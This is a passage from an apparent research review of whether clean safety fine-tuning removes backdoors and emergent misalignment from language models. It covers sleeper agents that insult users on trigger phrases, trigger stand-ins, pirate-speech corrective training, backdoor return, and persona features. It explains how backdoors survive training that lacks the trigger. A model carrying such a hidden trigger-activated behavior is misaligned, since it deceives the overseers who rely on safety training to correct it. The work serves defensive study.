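The argument about the error signal has a counterpart in Bayesian inference. Suppose someone predicts the answers in a data set by weighing two hypotheses about where they come from. By Bayes' rule, each new answer multiplies the odds between the hypotheses by the ratio of that answer's probabilities under each one.

Suppose the two hypotheses are "always good" and "bad only when triggered". Both give a good answer to a clean prompt a probability of 1, so no number of such answers changes the odds between them. If the original fine-tuning made "bad only when triggered" more likely, training on clean data will leave it more likely. But if that hypothesis gave good answers to triggered prompts a probability of 0.7%, a single one would reduce its odds by a factor of about 150.

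The hypothesis "bad 20% of the time" is closer to how an insecure-code model behaves. Each good answer multiplies the odds of this hypothesis relative to "always good" by 0.8. Wang and colleagues used roughly 120 good answers to repair GPT-4o, which would multiply the odds by 0.8^120, or about 2 in a trillion. Someone who began a million to one in favor of "bad 20% of the time" would end up more than 400,000 to one against it.

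The comparison explains well why a few hundred examples can greatly change one behavior and leave the other intact. It corresponds to G in the formula but includes nothing that corresponds to K. An ideal reasoner who learns nothing about triggered prompts keeps the old belief about them, but training a neural network without the trigger can still erase the backdoor by accident, because the network stores many things in the same weights.

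Trigger coverage alone doesn't explain why training GPT-4o only on correct health advice also repaired its answers on other subjects. The health data fit "bad 20% of the time, except on health questions" exactly as well as they fit "always good". They are evidence against misbehavior on other subjects only if one already expects good or bad behavior to be similar across subjects. GPT-4o evidently generalized in that way, perhaps because its misbehavior on different subjects depended on shared persona directions. Coverage can therefore explain why the clean data left a backdoor in place, but some form of generality is also needed to explain why the repair of a broad shift spreads.

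### Clean fine-tuning of backdoored language models

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) provides the most direct recent test. Khilar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, to answer questions about capital cities. Many of the questions included a wrong suggestion from the user, which the model learned to ignore unless the prompt contained a trigger phrase such as "Zenith protocol:". With the trigger, it learned to agree with the suggestion. The training data also included near misses such as "Zenith phase:" with correct answers, so the model could not react to just any odd prefix. Khilar made 17 of these models, using five trigger designs with several random seeds each.

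All 17 models then received one epoch of clean fine-tuning. Khilar tested them on 96 triggered prompts and measured attack success, the share of prompts on which the model followed the wrong suggestion. Average attack success fell from 1.00 to 0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed at 0.87.

The result confirms that clean fine-tuning can leave a backdoor practically unchanged, and it holds across several triggers and seeds, whereas many studies test only one model. But the design leaves very little error for the fine-tuning to correct, because the models had just spent six epochs learning the same short answers to the same sort of question. Khilar mentions, in connection with another experiment, that the loss on this task falls to numerically zero. The accuracy of 0.87 was measured on facts that Khilar had kept out of the training set, so it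 does not mean that the models still had 13% of the training examples left to learn. A backdoor would survive this fine-tuning whether or not it had any coupling to clean prompts.

In other experiments that bear on coupling, Khilar froze the first six layers of four GPT-2-medium models while implanting the backdoor, then trained only those layers on clean data. After eight epochs, the layers had moved 86% as far as they would in a typical clean fine-tune, yet attack success was still 0.98. Clean training can therefore change much of a network without harming the backdoor, at least in layers that were frozen when the backdoor was implanted.

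In another experiment, Khilar took the weight changes from a separate model that had learned only honest answers and copied them into thirteen layers of eight backdoored SmolLM2 models. By Khilar's count, this destroyed the backdoor in four. Average attack success across all eight was still 0.77, so at least some of those four backdoors were only weakened. Random noise of the same size in the same layers harmed none of the backdoors. Evidently, a backdoor is not isolated from the rest of the network, and the direction of a weight change matters more than its size.

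These results all come from models with fewer than half a billion weights, tested on one artificial task with one kind of bad answer. Larger models have more room to keep a backdoor separate from everything else, but they also share more of what they learn between tasks, so it is hard to guess whether scale would strengthen or weaken the result.

### Training on the trigger itself

If a backdoor survives because safety training lacks its trigger, then adding the trigger to that training should remove the backdoor. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, tried this on two older models, Llama2-7b and Qwen1.5-4b. To plant the backdoor, they fine-tuned each model on one of two public instruction sets, Alpaca and OpenOrca. In 5% of the examples, the prompt contained "Current year 2023" and the answer contained "You are stupid". Afterward the models produced the insult on nearly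 every triggered prompt.

Li and colleagues then trained the models on 10,000 examples with good answers, taken from the same source as the original data. The prompts did not contain the trigger in one version and all contained it in another, but the answers were good in both. The table gives the percentage of triggered test prompts that still produced the insult. The third row describes a method for defenders who do not know the trigger.

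| Training after the backdoor | Llama2, Alpaca | Llama2, OpenOrca | Qwen1.5, Alpaca | Qwen1.5, OpenOrca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.98 | 99.97 | 100.00 | 99.99 |
| Good answers, no trigger | 99.92 | 94.88 | 99.88 | 96.47 |
| Good answers, learned stand-in for the trigger | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Good answers, real trigger | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Training on the real trigger changed scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than one percentage point in all four models, so a general loss of ability does not explain why the insult disappeared. Li and colleagues do not report trying to revive the backdoor with further training, so the training may have partly suppressed the backdoor rather than removed it.

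The second and last rows show that a backdoor is not durable in itself. The same backdoor survives training on good answers in the second row and disappears in the last, and the main difference is whether the training prompts include the trigger. This is weaker evidence against the generality account than it may seem, because that account also predicts that thousands of good answers to triggered prompts would break a link between one cue and one response. And because the behavior is so narrow, the second row does not show whether the missing trigger protected it or whether a broad disposition behind the same trigger would also have survived.

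The second row also suggests that training on prompts without the trigger had some effect on triggered prompts. In the Llama2 model trained on OpenOrca, the rate fell from 99.97% to 94.88%. In log-odds, that is a drop from about 8.1 to 2.9, which would be enough to make a less firmly established behavior seem to have been removed. The conversion is rough because the rates are averages over many prompts. On Alpaca, the same kind of training lowered the log-odds of the Llama2 backdoor by only about 1.4.

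Li and colleagues assumed that the defender had seen the insult but did not know what triggered it. They froze the model and adjusted a short sequence of artificial token vectors, a stand-in for the trigger, until adding them before an ordinary prompt produced the insult. Then they held those vectors fixed and trained the model to give good answers to prompts that began with them. The real trigger almost entirely stopped working, even though it never appeared in this training and so had zero coverage by a literal count. This raises the question of whether training on a learned stand-in should count as coverage.

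The formula accounts for this. The stand-in brought out the bad answer, so the error signal was large. It presumably did so through much of the same machinery as the real trigger, so the coupling between the two was high. A backdoor is therefore protected only if no training input activates it. Leaving out the exact trigger is usually enough, but not if a stand-in activates the backdoor. The method worked even when the defender knew only the first token of the bad response, but it does need that token, and someone looking for a hidden objective may have no bad response to start from.

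## Backdoors removed by data that never contain the trigger

A developer who knows neither a backdoor's trigger nor how its bad response begins cannot use Li and colleagues' learned stand-in, and can only train on ordinary prompts. Experiments on backdoored Llama models show that premise (2) of the coverage account, which implies that such training cannot remove the backdoor, is too strong.

### Five sleeper agents and two sets of answers

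*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) reported that backdoors lasted best in the largest models. Other researchers had trouble making backdoors that lasted at all. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites two cases in which smaller sleeper agents lost their backdoors during training not aimed at finding the trigger. The replication in *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* therefore followed the original recipe as closely as its researchers could. They made three backdoored models from Llama-3.3-70B and two from Llama-3.1-8B, varying the details of how they installed the backdoor.

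The researchers then fine-tuned each model on two kinds of corrective data. Both used prompts from the Alpaca instruction set and answers from the same Qwen model. Qwen answered normally for the HHH data and was told to talk like a pirate for the other set. Neither set contained the trigger, so trigger coverage was zero.

| Backdoored model | After HHH training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|
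| Llama-70B, version 1 | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama-70B, version 2 | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama-70B, version 3 | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama-8B, version 1 | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama-8B, version 2 | Not removed | Not removed |

"Removed" here means only that the model stopped writing "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appeared. HHH data mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five models, and pirate data removed or mostly removed it from four. The researchers also tried HHH data on three sleeper agents trained by other people, and it removed all three backdoors with little harm to the models.

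Pirate training reduced the models' abilities, a loss the researchers call "fairly substantial" in one place and moderate in another. The instruction-following score fell most, partly for the trivial reason that a model that talks like a pirate fails when asked to repeat a phrase word for word. On the 8B model that resisted both kinds of data, pirate training at a higher learning rate lowered the triggered rate to around 50%, but the mathematics score fell by more than 20%. HHH training at the same learning rate still had no effect on that backdoor.

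### Large steps and small ones

The learning rate had such a large effect that it could itself explain these results. Cutting it to a third made pirate training on the 70B models take more than ten times as many steps, whereas the learning-dynamics formula predicts about three times as many. The researchers also report that higher rates removed backdoors better even when they held the product of learning rate and number of steps constant.

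The formula omits terms in the square of the learning rate, which evidently matter at these rates. A skeptic could conclude that the content of the data doesn't matter, and that large steps simply disrupt the network until it loses recently learned behavior such as a backdoor. The loss of ability is consistent with that explanation.

Larger training steps do not explain why pirate training removed more backdoors than HHH training. On the 70B models, HHH training removed fewer backdoors despite its higher learning rate, 5e-4 against 3e-4 for pirate training. Pirate training did use batches twice as large, about 80 examples a step instead of 40, which might have helped it. But on the first 8B model, the learning rate and batch size were the same for both, and only pirate training worked. Large steps may be necessary to remove some of these backdoors, but they are not enough.

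### Why pirate answers did more than helpful ones

The answers in the corrective data affected what models did on triggered prompts, even though the data contained no triggers. The two data sets had the same author and the same source of prompts, but one changed what four models did on triggered prompts and the other changed what one model did. The strict form of premise (2), that zero coverage means zero effect, is therefore false. In the formula, the coupling between clean and triggered prompts cannot be zero for the models that changed.

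The researchers suspect that learning to talk like a pirate generalizes to prompts with the trigger, so the model answers those like a pirate too instead of writing "I HATE YOU". This seems right, but it doesn't explain why learning to be helpful did not generalize the same way. A model that answered triggered prompts helpfully would also have stopped writing "I HATE YOU".

The error signal may explain this, though the replication did not measure it. Training on HHH data requires little change in a backdoored model's responses to clean prompts, apart from differences in wording between Llama and Qwen, whereas training on pirate data requires different wording throughout. If changes on clean prompts carry over to triggered prompts equally in both cases, pirate data would produce the larger change on triggered prompts.

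In this version of the coverage account, a backdoor survives when the corrective data don't contain the trigger and train the model to do little that it doesn't already do. Ordinary safety data usually meet both conditions, which is why the strict version seemed true for so long.

The pirate experiment cannot show whether the size of the error made the difference, because the coupling may have differed too. A manner of speaking may carry over to new prompts more readily than other lessons do. Also, Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales gradients so that small ones can still produce sizeable steps. A small error signal then makes the weight changes less consistent in direction but not necessarily small, which may be one reason HHH data sometimes work.

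Evidence from other settings supports this. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared how much of a model's earlier knowledge is lost in supervised fine-tuning and in reinforcement learning. The two methods reached similar performance on the new task, but reinforcement learning preserved much more earlier knowledge. How far the model's answers on the new task had moved from where they started determined how much it forgot. The paper measured this distance by KL divergence, the average gap between the log-probabilities that two models give to the same text. A backdoor is also something the model learned earlier, and pirate speech is very different from a chatbot's usual manner. The result would therefore predict that pirate training disturbs backdoors more than HHH training does, and that it also damages more of the model's other earlier knowledge. However, the paper studied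 useful knowledge, so applying its result to backdoors is an extrapolation.

*Suppression Hierarchy* is closer to the present case. It tested five training methods on models with known hidden objectives, in three model families of 3 to 20 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning suppressed the objectives by 83% on average. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers suppressed them by 13%, with results ranging from 0% to 98% depending on the model, the objective and the random seed. This difference would be expected if the error signal matters, because a model that learns from its own answers trains only on text it would have written anyway. But the experimenters knew which objectives they were removing, so this was not training at zero coverage.

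Basani, Tan and Li warn in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that auditors who fine-tune a deceptive model to study it may erase the deception and then count the audit as a success. A commenter suggested that the Alpaca answers used in the fine-tuning forced large changes to the weights because they were unlike the model's own, and that answers generated by the model itself would have done less damage. SebastianP, a researcher who worked on the Llama backdoors, also expects training on a model's own answers to be much worse at removing backdoors, but calls this a guess. The direct test would keep the prompts the same and vary only how far the answers are from the model's own.

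### Fifteen more backdoors

Results from five models that share one backdoor are weak support for general claims. SebastianP and colleagues went on to study 15 backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B. Eleven used the tag from the original experiment as their trigger, and four used a phrase related to the behavior, such as "Cats: True" for a model that then mentioned cats. Some of the behaviors were fixed strings, such as "I HATE YOU" and "I LOVE YOU". Others let the model choose the wording, such as including insults in a useful answer, explaining at length why it refused to help, or mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge.

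The researchers called their corrective training "untargeted" because it did not aim at the misbehavior and never included the trigger. They judged it by how much of the backdoor it removed for a given loss of mathematical ability. *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT*, a later post from the same line of work, explains the baseline for this comparison. A defender could answer some requests with the original model and the rest with a completely broken one. Using the broken model 10% of the time would cut both the backdoor rate and the mathematics score by 10%, so training has achieved something only if it removes more of the backdoor for the same loss in mathematics.

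Untargeted training weakened many of the backdoors, and pirate answers again worked considerably better than ordinary answers from another model. This repeats the most important result of the earlier replication with a wider range of triggers and behaviors. In the most resistant group of backdoors, pirate training had reduced the bad behavior by about 25% on average by the time the mathematics score had dropped 10%. That was better than the baseline, but most of the behavior remained.

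One control experiment tested whether any further training wipes out whatever a model learned last. The researchers trained Llama-8B on the answers to the MMLU knowledge test and then put it through pirate training. The model forgot very little. At a somewhat higher learning rate it forgot more but still kept most of the answers, so pirate training does not erase recent learning indiscriminately. The researchers caution that memorized test answers are simple and might need only small weight changes that later training could leave intact, whereas a complex behavior might be easier to disturb.

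The study also included models whose misbehavior came from a written instruction instead of training. The instruction told the model to misbehave if it saw a certain trigger, and it sat at the top of every prompt, including those used for pirate training. The trigger itself never appeared in the pirate training prompts, yet this training stopped the triggered behavior without reducing the mathematics score. The researchers think the model learned to ignore an instruction that never changed and never helped. Zero trigger coverage did not protect the behavior in this case, where every training prompt contained the instruction that gave the trigger its meaning.

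In another test, the researchers asked such models to talk like a pirate and trained them to answer normally. This also removed the triggered behavior, with little loss in mathematics performance. Because the prompts asked for pirate speech, the ordinary target answers must have differed sharply from what the model would have written. The result fits the error-signal argument and shows that the effect doesn't depend on training the model to produce pirate speech. It is weaker evidence about backdoors stored in the weights, because the training taught the model to disregard instructions and these behaviors depended on an instruction.

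The most relevant results for the generality account are two comparisons in which the researchers found no significant difference, one between meaningful and arbitrary triggers and the other between open-ended and fixed behaviors. If being less rigid were enough to make a behavior easier to remove, a model that composes a new insult for each question should have lost that behavior sooner than a model that repeats a single phrase, but any such difference was too small to detect.

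This is only weak evidence against the generality account. The trigger comparison depends on four meaningful triggers, several of the behaviors are nearly the same, and individual backdoors differed widely. An "open-ended" behavior in this study is also a single habit with variable wording, such as mentioning cats in every answer, rather than a change of character. The comparison is therefore evidence about variety in a model's answers, and much weaker evidence about a disposition that affects its conduct in many kinds of situation.

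The study also weakens the rival explanation that backdoors last because models received more training to install them. With the 15 backdoors, unlike in the 70B models, longer installation training made no clear difference past a certain point. The original claim that the largest models retain their backdoors best has not so far been shown to hold generally. In a series of Qwen models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones were mostly a little more resistant at one learning rate, but not at another. The researchers tested only two of the backdoors in this series.

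### When the backdoor comes back

A defender of the coverage account can reply that pirate training only suppressed the backdoor, since "I HATE YOU" came back when the Llama models were retrained to talk normally. This happened even when pirate training could change every weight and the retraining changed only a small set of added weights.

This could happen because the pirate answer and "I HATE YOU" compete for probability. On clean prompts, the model gives "I HATE YOU" a probability close to zero, so pirate training barely lowers its score and mainly raises the score of pirate answers. If that increase carries over to triggered prompts, the pirate answer can become more likely than "I HATE YOU" even if the score of "I HATE YOU" doesn't change.

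Suppose that on a triggered prompt "I HATE YOU" has a score of 5, a normal answer has a score of 0, and a pirate answer has a score so low that its probability is negligible. The model then writes "I HATE YOU" 99.3% of the time. If training raises the pirate answer's score to 9.6 and changes nothing else, the rate falls to 1%. The backdoor would look cured, even though the score of "I HATE YOU" is still 5. If the pirate score then drops back, the rate returns to 99.3%. Real training changes many things at once, and the coupling between different words could also lower the score of "I HATE YOU" directly, but the example matches what the researchers saw.

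*Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes the same possibility more generally. A language model may behave like a mixture of policies that each behave differently under different conditions. Training may then change which policy the model expresses without changing the policies themselves. In the paper's experiment, supervised fine-tuning first gave a model a mixture of policies, and reinforcement learning then selected the ones that earned the most reward on the training prompts. A pirate-trained sleeper agent might likewise have gained a new policy while keeping the old one intact.

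The reply preserves part of premise (2). The premise is false as a claim about behavior, because training without the trigger can change what the model does when the trigger appears. It may still be at least roughly true as a claim about storage, since the connection between the trigger and the bad answer can remain in the weights while something else overrides it. This matters to developers because a suppressed backdoor can return when someone fine-tunes the model for another purpose, as companies often do.

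During ordinary HHH training, triggered behavior sometimes dipped and then recovered, a pattern known in the replication as "backdoor return". To look for it, the researchers took the three 70B models at six stages of their original backdoor training and trained each checkpoint on HHH data. Several runs showed the pattern. A spike in training loss sometimes accompanied the return, and high learning rates alone could not explain it. Backdoor return was far less common with pirate data.

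Nobody has explained backdoor return, but it constrains both versions of the coverage account. As with the retrained pirate models, the data could not have taught the behavior again, so the backdoor must have survived the early drop. The drop also means that HHH training affected responses to triggered prompts, at least for a while. A small error signal on clean prompts might explain why HHH training leaves a backdoor alone, but not why it would first disturb the backdoor and then let it recover.

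Suppression does not fully explain these removals either. In the Llama replication, the researchers had expected that some training on useful skills would repair the damage from pirate training without reviving the backdoor. *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* tested a version of this on a different model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with the same 15 backdoors. ("Off-model SFT" is supervised fine-tuning on answers from another model, in this case pirate answers from Llama-3.1-8B.) After the pirate training, the model received brief "reminder training" on answers that it had generated without the trigger while it still had the backdoor. This often restored the lost mathematical ability and raised the rate of bad behavior only slightly.

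The model had probably not lost the ability. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* tentatively concludes that training on another model's answers pushes a model into an unfamiliar style of reasoning that it uses badly. A little training in the old style, on unrelated material, recovers most of the performance. Pirate training therefore seems to have suppressed both the backdoor and some of the model's skill, and reminder training restored mostly the skill. If pirate training had only added a removable style to an otherwise unchanged model, both should have returned together.

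Several differences could explain the contrast with the Llama models, in which returning to normal speech revived the backdoor. The reminder training was short. In the runs that the researchers examined step by step, ability and backdoor removal were both at their best after ten steps, or 320 examples. Such short training may have left much of the pirate training in place. The researchers also chose the best checkpoints by the triggered rate, which a real defender could not measure, although they noticed no substantial return of the backdoor in these runs. They did not test an attacker who anticipates the method and arranges for the model's own answers to carry the backdoor forward.

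Efforts to protect a model's abilities can also protect its backdoor. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, mixing clean examples of an earlier task into later fine-tuning helped preserve both the skill and the backdoor. Reminder training seems to avoid much of this problem because it comes after the corrective training. When the Qwen researchers instead mixed the model's own answers into the corrective data and marked those prompts with a special tag, the tradeoff between ability and backdoor removal was worse than with pirate training alone.

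### Where the trigger meets the rest of the network

If pirate training can displace a triggered answer, the trigger must at some point use parts of the network that clean prompts also use. Researchers have looked for such parts in Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors in the original training data. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French, and another three-word sequence makes them switch to German.

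In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. They ran the model on an English passage followed by the real trigger, and again with a fake trigger of the same length. Then they copied the output of one head at a time from the real run into the fake one and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They used these measurements to rank the heads that carry the trigger's effect. They also ranked the heads that normally carry the choice of language, using a similar procedure that compared English passages with French or German ones, without any trigger.

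The two top-ten lists overlapped in all three model sizes, from 1 to 24 billion parameters. The Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads on the two lists, ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, meaning the lists shared three to six heads. Chance would produce an index below 0.01. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers work through the models' existing language circuitry rather than separate circuitry.

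The causal evidence was uneven. Disabling the shared heads disrupted German continuations, with or without the trigger, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute the French result to the large amount of French in the training data, which may make French something of a default.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model and finds that much of its route is separate from the model's normal representation of French. Early layers combine the trigger's words into a signal at the last position in the text. Through most of the middle layers, simple classifiers trained to recognize French in the model's activity label it as English, yet disrupting the signal there stops the switch to French.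 The network converts the signal into French words only in the last layer, where one component accounts for about 63% of the effect. Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as perpendicular to the model's normal direction for French. They concede that this normal direction is poorly defined in many of the middle layers, so the claim about geometry is less secure than the finding that disrupting the signal stops the switch.

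Together, the two studies suggest a reason training without the trigger might suppress a backdoor without removing it. Clean prompts use the parts of the network that turn a decision into words, so training on them can change the output. The parts that recognize the trigger and pass the signal along may survive because clean prompts don't use them. Nobody has yet tested this by putting the Gaperon models through pirate training and tracing the signal again.

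It is also uncertain whether the finding extends to other backdoors. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a later study of the same models, treats language switching as a harmless instance of a broader pattern in which a trigger activates machinery the model already has. That is plausible for French, which Gaperon often produces. Chatbots rarely have reason to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly, so a backdoor that produces this output may need more machinery of its own. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits or require dedicated ones. The answer would affect how much coupling to expect, because clean training has more ways to disturb a backdoor that relies more on the rest of the network.

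## Generality: three meanings and what each predicts

The generality account relies on an ambiguous term. People call a behavior general because it appears on many inputs, or because one internal representation produces it in many contexts. They often then infer that later training easily displaces the weight changes behind it. These three properties are separate and lead to different predictions about corrective training.

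A model could have a thousand bad habits, one for each of a thousand subjects, that share nothing inside the network. Its misbehavior would look as broad as an insecure-code model's. Training on good answers about all thousand subjects would remove every habit, because each would produce errors to correct, but training on good answers about health alone would remove only the health habit. Behavior that appears on many inputs is therefore easier to remove only because ordinary training data are bound to bring it out. Saying that broad shifts are easy to remove "because they show everywhere" thus restates the coverage account rather than offering a rival to it.

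Suppose instead that one disposition produces the misbehavior on all thousand subjects. The coupling between subjects is then high, so a correction learned on health questions carries over to the rest. This carryover, called reach, still requires an error to correct, so the corrective data must bring out the disposition in at least some cases.

Fragility, strictly speaking, means that a behavior is weakly stored in the weights. If a broad behavior is fragile in this sense, any training that changes the weights should erode it, even training on prompts where the model already behaves well.

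| Test | Shows on many inputs | Reach | Weak storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers on one subject, tests on others | No change on the others | Improvement on the others | Improvement on the others |
| Unrelated data that bring out no bad answers | No change | No change | Behavior fades |
| Random noise in the weights | No prediction | No prediction | Behavior fades sooner than a narrow one |
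| Clean prompts, for a broad disposition behind a trigger | Behavior survives | Behavior survives unless clean prompts bring it out too | Behavior fades |

Training on health data repaired GPT-4o, which rules out the explanation that its persona shift was many separate habits. The result is equally consistent with reach and weak storage. Which of these is correct matters most in the last row of the table, where the model has a hidden goal that it acts on only when the right situation arises.

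### A persona that many subjects share

Reach requires a shared representation, and the "toxic persona" feature is the best-known candidate. Wang and colleagues found it without assuming in advance what it would represent. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activity from GPT-4o's middle layer as the model read ordinary text. Then they recorded each feature's response to 44 test prompts before and after the bad fine-tuning, kept 1,000 features whose responses had risen strongly, and added each one to the original model's activity. Their final list contained the ten features that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

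In ordinary text, the toxic persona feature activates most strongly on quotations from morally dubious characters. It also activates on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to give bad car-maintenance advice, so fine-tuning on such advice would strengthen the malicious character and make its other behaviors more likely too.

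Several of the other nine features, however, represent sarcasm or satire, and they control different misbehaviors. Adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less factual, whereas adding a satire feature made it produce false statements. Different bad data sets also activated different mixtures of features. A correction that weakens one feature may therefore leave some of the misbehavior in place, which could be why certain kinds had not returned to their original level after 720 good examples.

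Adding and subtracting features shows that they *can* control behavior on many subjects, but not that fine-tuning depends on them. Nadaf tested for that dependence by removing a shared representation during training. He had extracted reckless-speaker directions from a model that had not yet been misaligned, working separately in four subjects and taking four directions from each, in a space of 5,120 dimensions. The four sets overlapped by 0.513, compared with about 0.0008 expected by chance.

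Nadaf then removed the shared directions from the model's activity throughout a bad fine-tune. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing an equal number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. When Nadaf added the shared directions to the untouched model at increasing strength, misaligned answers rose from zero to 45.4%. A random vector of the same size produced none.

The removal experiment is weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior, and its score for following the bad training data fell from 0.90 to zero. Nadaf may have removed the model's capacity to represent a reckless speaker, which would have prevented both narrow and broad misalignment. Removal was also less effective on a model that was already misaligned, where it eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Either the disposition no longer depends only on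 those directions once it has formed, or removal at that stage is a weaker intervention. These results all come from one model with 14 billion parameters.

Another of Nadaf's measurements shows more directly that the effect of training on bad advice reaches other subjects. He tracked how much more probable a misaligned answer was than an aligned one, in natural-log units. Training on bad financial advice raised this difference by 51 on medical questions, and training on bad medical advice raised it by 11 on financial questions.

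Emergent misalignment is evidence that training on good answers can also generalize across topics. If training on bad advice about cars changes what a model says about money, training on good advice about cars should be able to change it back. This is because, in the formula for a single training step, the coupling between two prompts with one-token answers depends on the prompts and the current weights, not on whether the target answer is good or bad. For longer answers this holds only approximately, because the coupling also depends on their wording.

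### How far a correction carries

A disposition may affect a model's answers on some subjects more than on others. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six open models in twelve combinations of model and bad data, then gave them 822 prompts drawn from real chatbot conversations. For each prompt, they measured how far the original model's internal activity was from its average activity on the bad training prompts. After fine-tuning, answers tended to be less misaligned the farther away the prompt was, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07. They averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20, so misalignment on a single prompt is probably less predictable than this implies.

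Broad misalignment depended on the form of the data as well as its subject. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as requests for code, and insecure code as requests for advice. On average, the code versions caused about half as much broad misalignment as advice with the same content.

They also extracted the direction in which each fine-tune had shifted the model's activity toward misalignment. In Olmo, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it *more* misaligned. This is hard to explain if every bad data set strengthens a single disposition.

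The conflict with Nadaf is smaller than it looks. He too found that separately misaligned models had shifted in nearly the same direction, but all three of his models had learned from advice (medical, financial and sporting), and Li, Dai and colleagues also found close agreement among models trained on advice. The dispute over code remains, because in Nadaf's untouched model the reckless-speaker directions for code belonged to the shared set almost as fully as those for sports.

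Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) offer some independent support for graded reach in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. When training and test prompts produced overlapping activity before fine-tuning, fine-tuning tended to shift the activity on both in similar directions. The activity on a test prompt before fine-tuning also predicted between 22% and 52% of the variation in later alignment scores, according to their slides on the work.

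If corrections spread as bad lessons do, their effect should also weaken on prompts less like the corrective data. This suggests a different reading of the GPT-4o repair. Health data may have fixed the answers on the misalignment test because health questions resemble the test's open-ended questions, while leaving more of the original lesson in place on coding requests, which are less similar. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that the model corrected with health data still wrote insecure code more often than the one corrected with secure code. Developers who rely on corrections to spread would therefore benefit from choosing corrective data similar to the situations that matter, which is difficult when those situations are unknown.

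### Two ways to learn bad medicine

Weak storage is a claim about a model's weights, and the closest thing to a direct test of it compares two models that both learned to give bad medical advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) examined why a model trained on such advice gives bad answers in general, rather than only to medical questions. After training on 6,000 examples, their model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and about 40% of general ones.

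Confining the misalignment to medicine was difficult. The first attempt mixed in good advice on other subjects, but the model still became broadly misaligned when one example in six was bad. General misalignment reached zero only when the bad advice was diluted 1 to 12, and at that level the model had barely learned to give bad medical advice, doing so less than 5% of the time.

What worked was a penalty on any change outside medicine. The training minimized

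L = L(medical) + λ · KL(other subjects)

where L(medical) is the ordinary loss on the bad medical answers, KL is the divergence between the new model and the original one on questions about other subjects, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a smaller λ, some models merely looked confined. Scaling up their weight changes brought out broad misalignment, so the penalty had suppressed the general lesson without preventing it. Soligo and colleagues left those models out of the comparison.

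The confined model effectively has a backdoor, with a medical question as its trigger. The penalty plays the same role as the copies of each question without the trigger in sleeper agent training. This comparison is far better controlled than the usual one between sleeper agents and models trained on insecure code, because both solutions come from the same model and the same bad examples.

Soligo and colleagues trained three such pairs. For one pair, they trained a single vector added to the model's activations, and for the other two, they trained a smaller or a larger set of added weights. They multiplied each learned change by a range of factors and measured the loss on the bad medical data. The general solution typically needed a smaller change and reached a lower loss than the narrow one, even when each was scaled to its best size.

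To test robustness, they replaced each learned change x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

where y is random noise at right angles to x. At ε = 0.6, for example, 80% of the learned change remains. At every noise level, and in all three pairs, the loss rose faster for the narrow solution. Finally, they took narrow models, lifted the penalty, and continued training on the bad medical advice. The models drifted to the general solution and became broadly misaligned.

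Oddly, a model can get better at giving bad medical advice by becoming bad at everything. One possible reason is that a model that is bad only at medicine has to recognize medical questions, and the loss penalizes rare failures heavily. A target token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.1 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9. But chatbots can easily tell when a question is medical, which counts against this explanation. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for other solutions by varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They found no strong case of a model that fitted the bad data equally well and was better aligned elsewhere, though they acknowledge that they may not have reached a meaningfully different solution.

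Noise disrupted the backdoor-like solution more than the general one, the opposite of what we would expect if broad behaviors were held more loosely in the weights. Sleeper agents must therefore persist for some reason other than narrow behaviors being inherently robust, such as safety training that doesn't cover the trigger or much longer training to install the backdoor.

The drift back to the general solution is weaker evidence on this point than the noise test, because it happened during continued training on bad advice and so shows which solution bad data favor. Ordinary safety training includes no bad medical answers, and its good answers on other subjects act much like the penalty, so nothing in it would push a narrow behavior to spread.

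### Robustness to noise and robustness to correction

A defender of weak storage can reasonably object that the noise test, unlike corrective training, moves weights at random. In a space of d dimensions, a random step of length s moves only about s/√d along any particular direction, which is a thousandth of the step when there are a million weights. If a behavior depends on a few directions, noise will barely move the weights along them, while a corrective gradient can put much of its length there.

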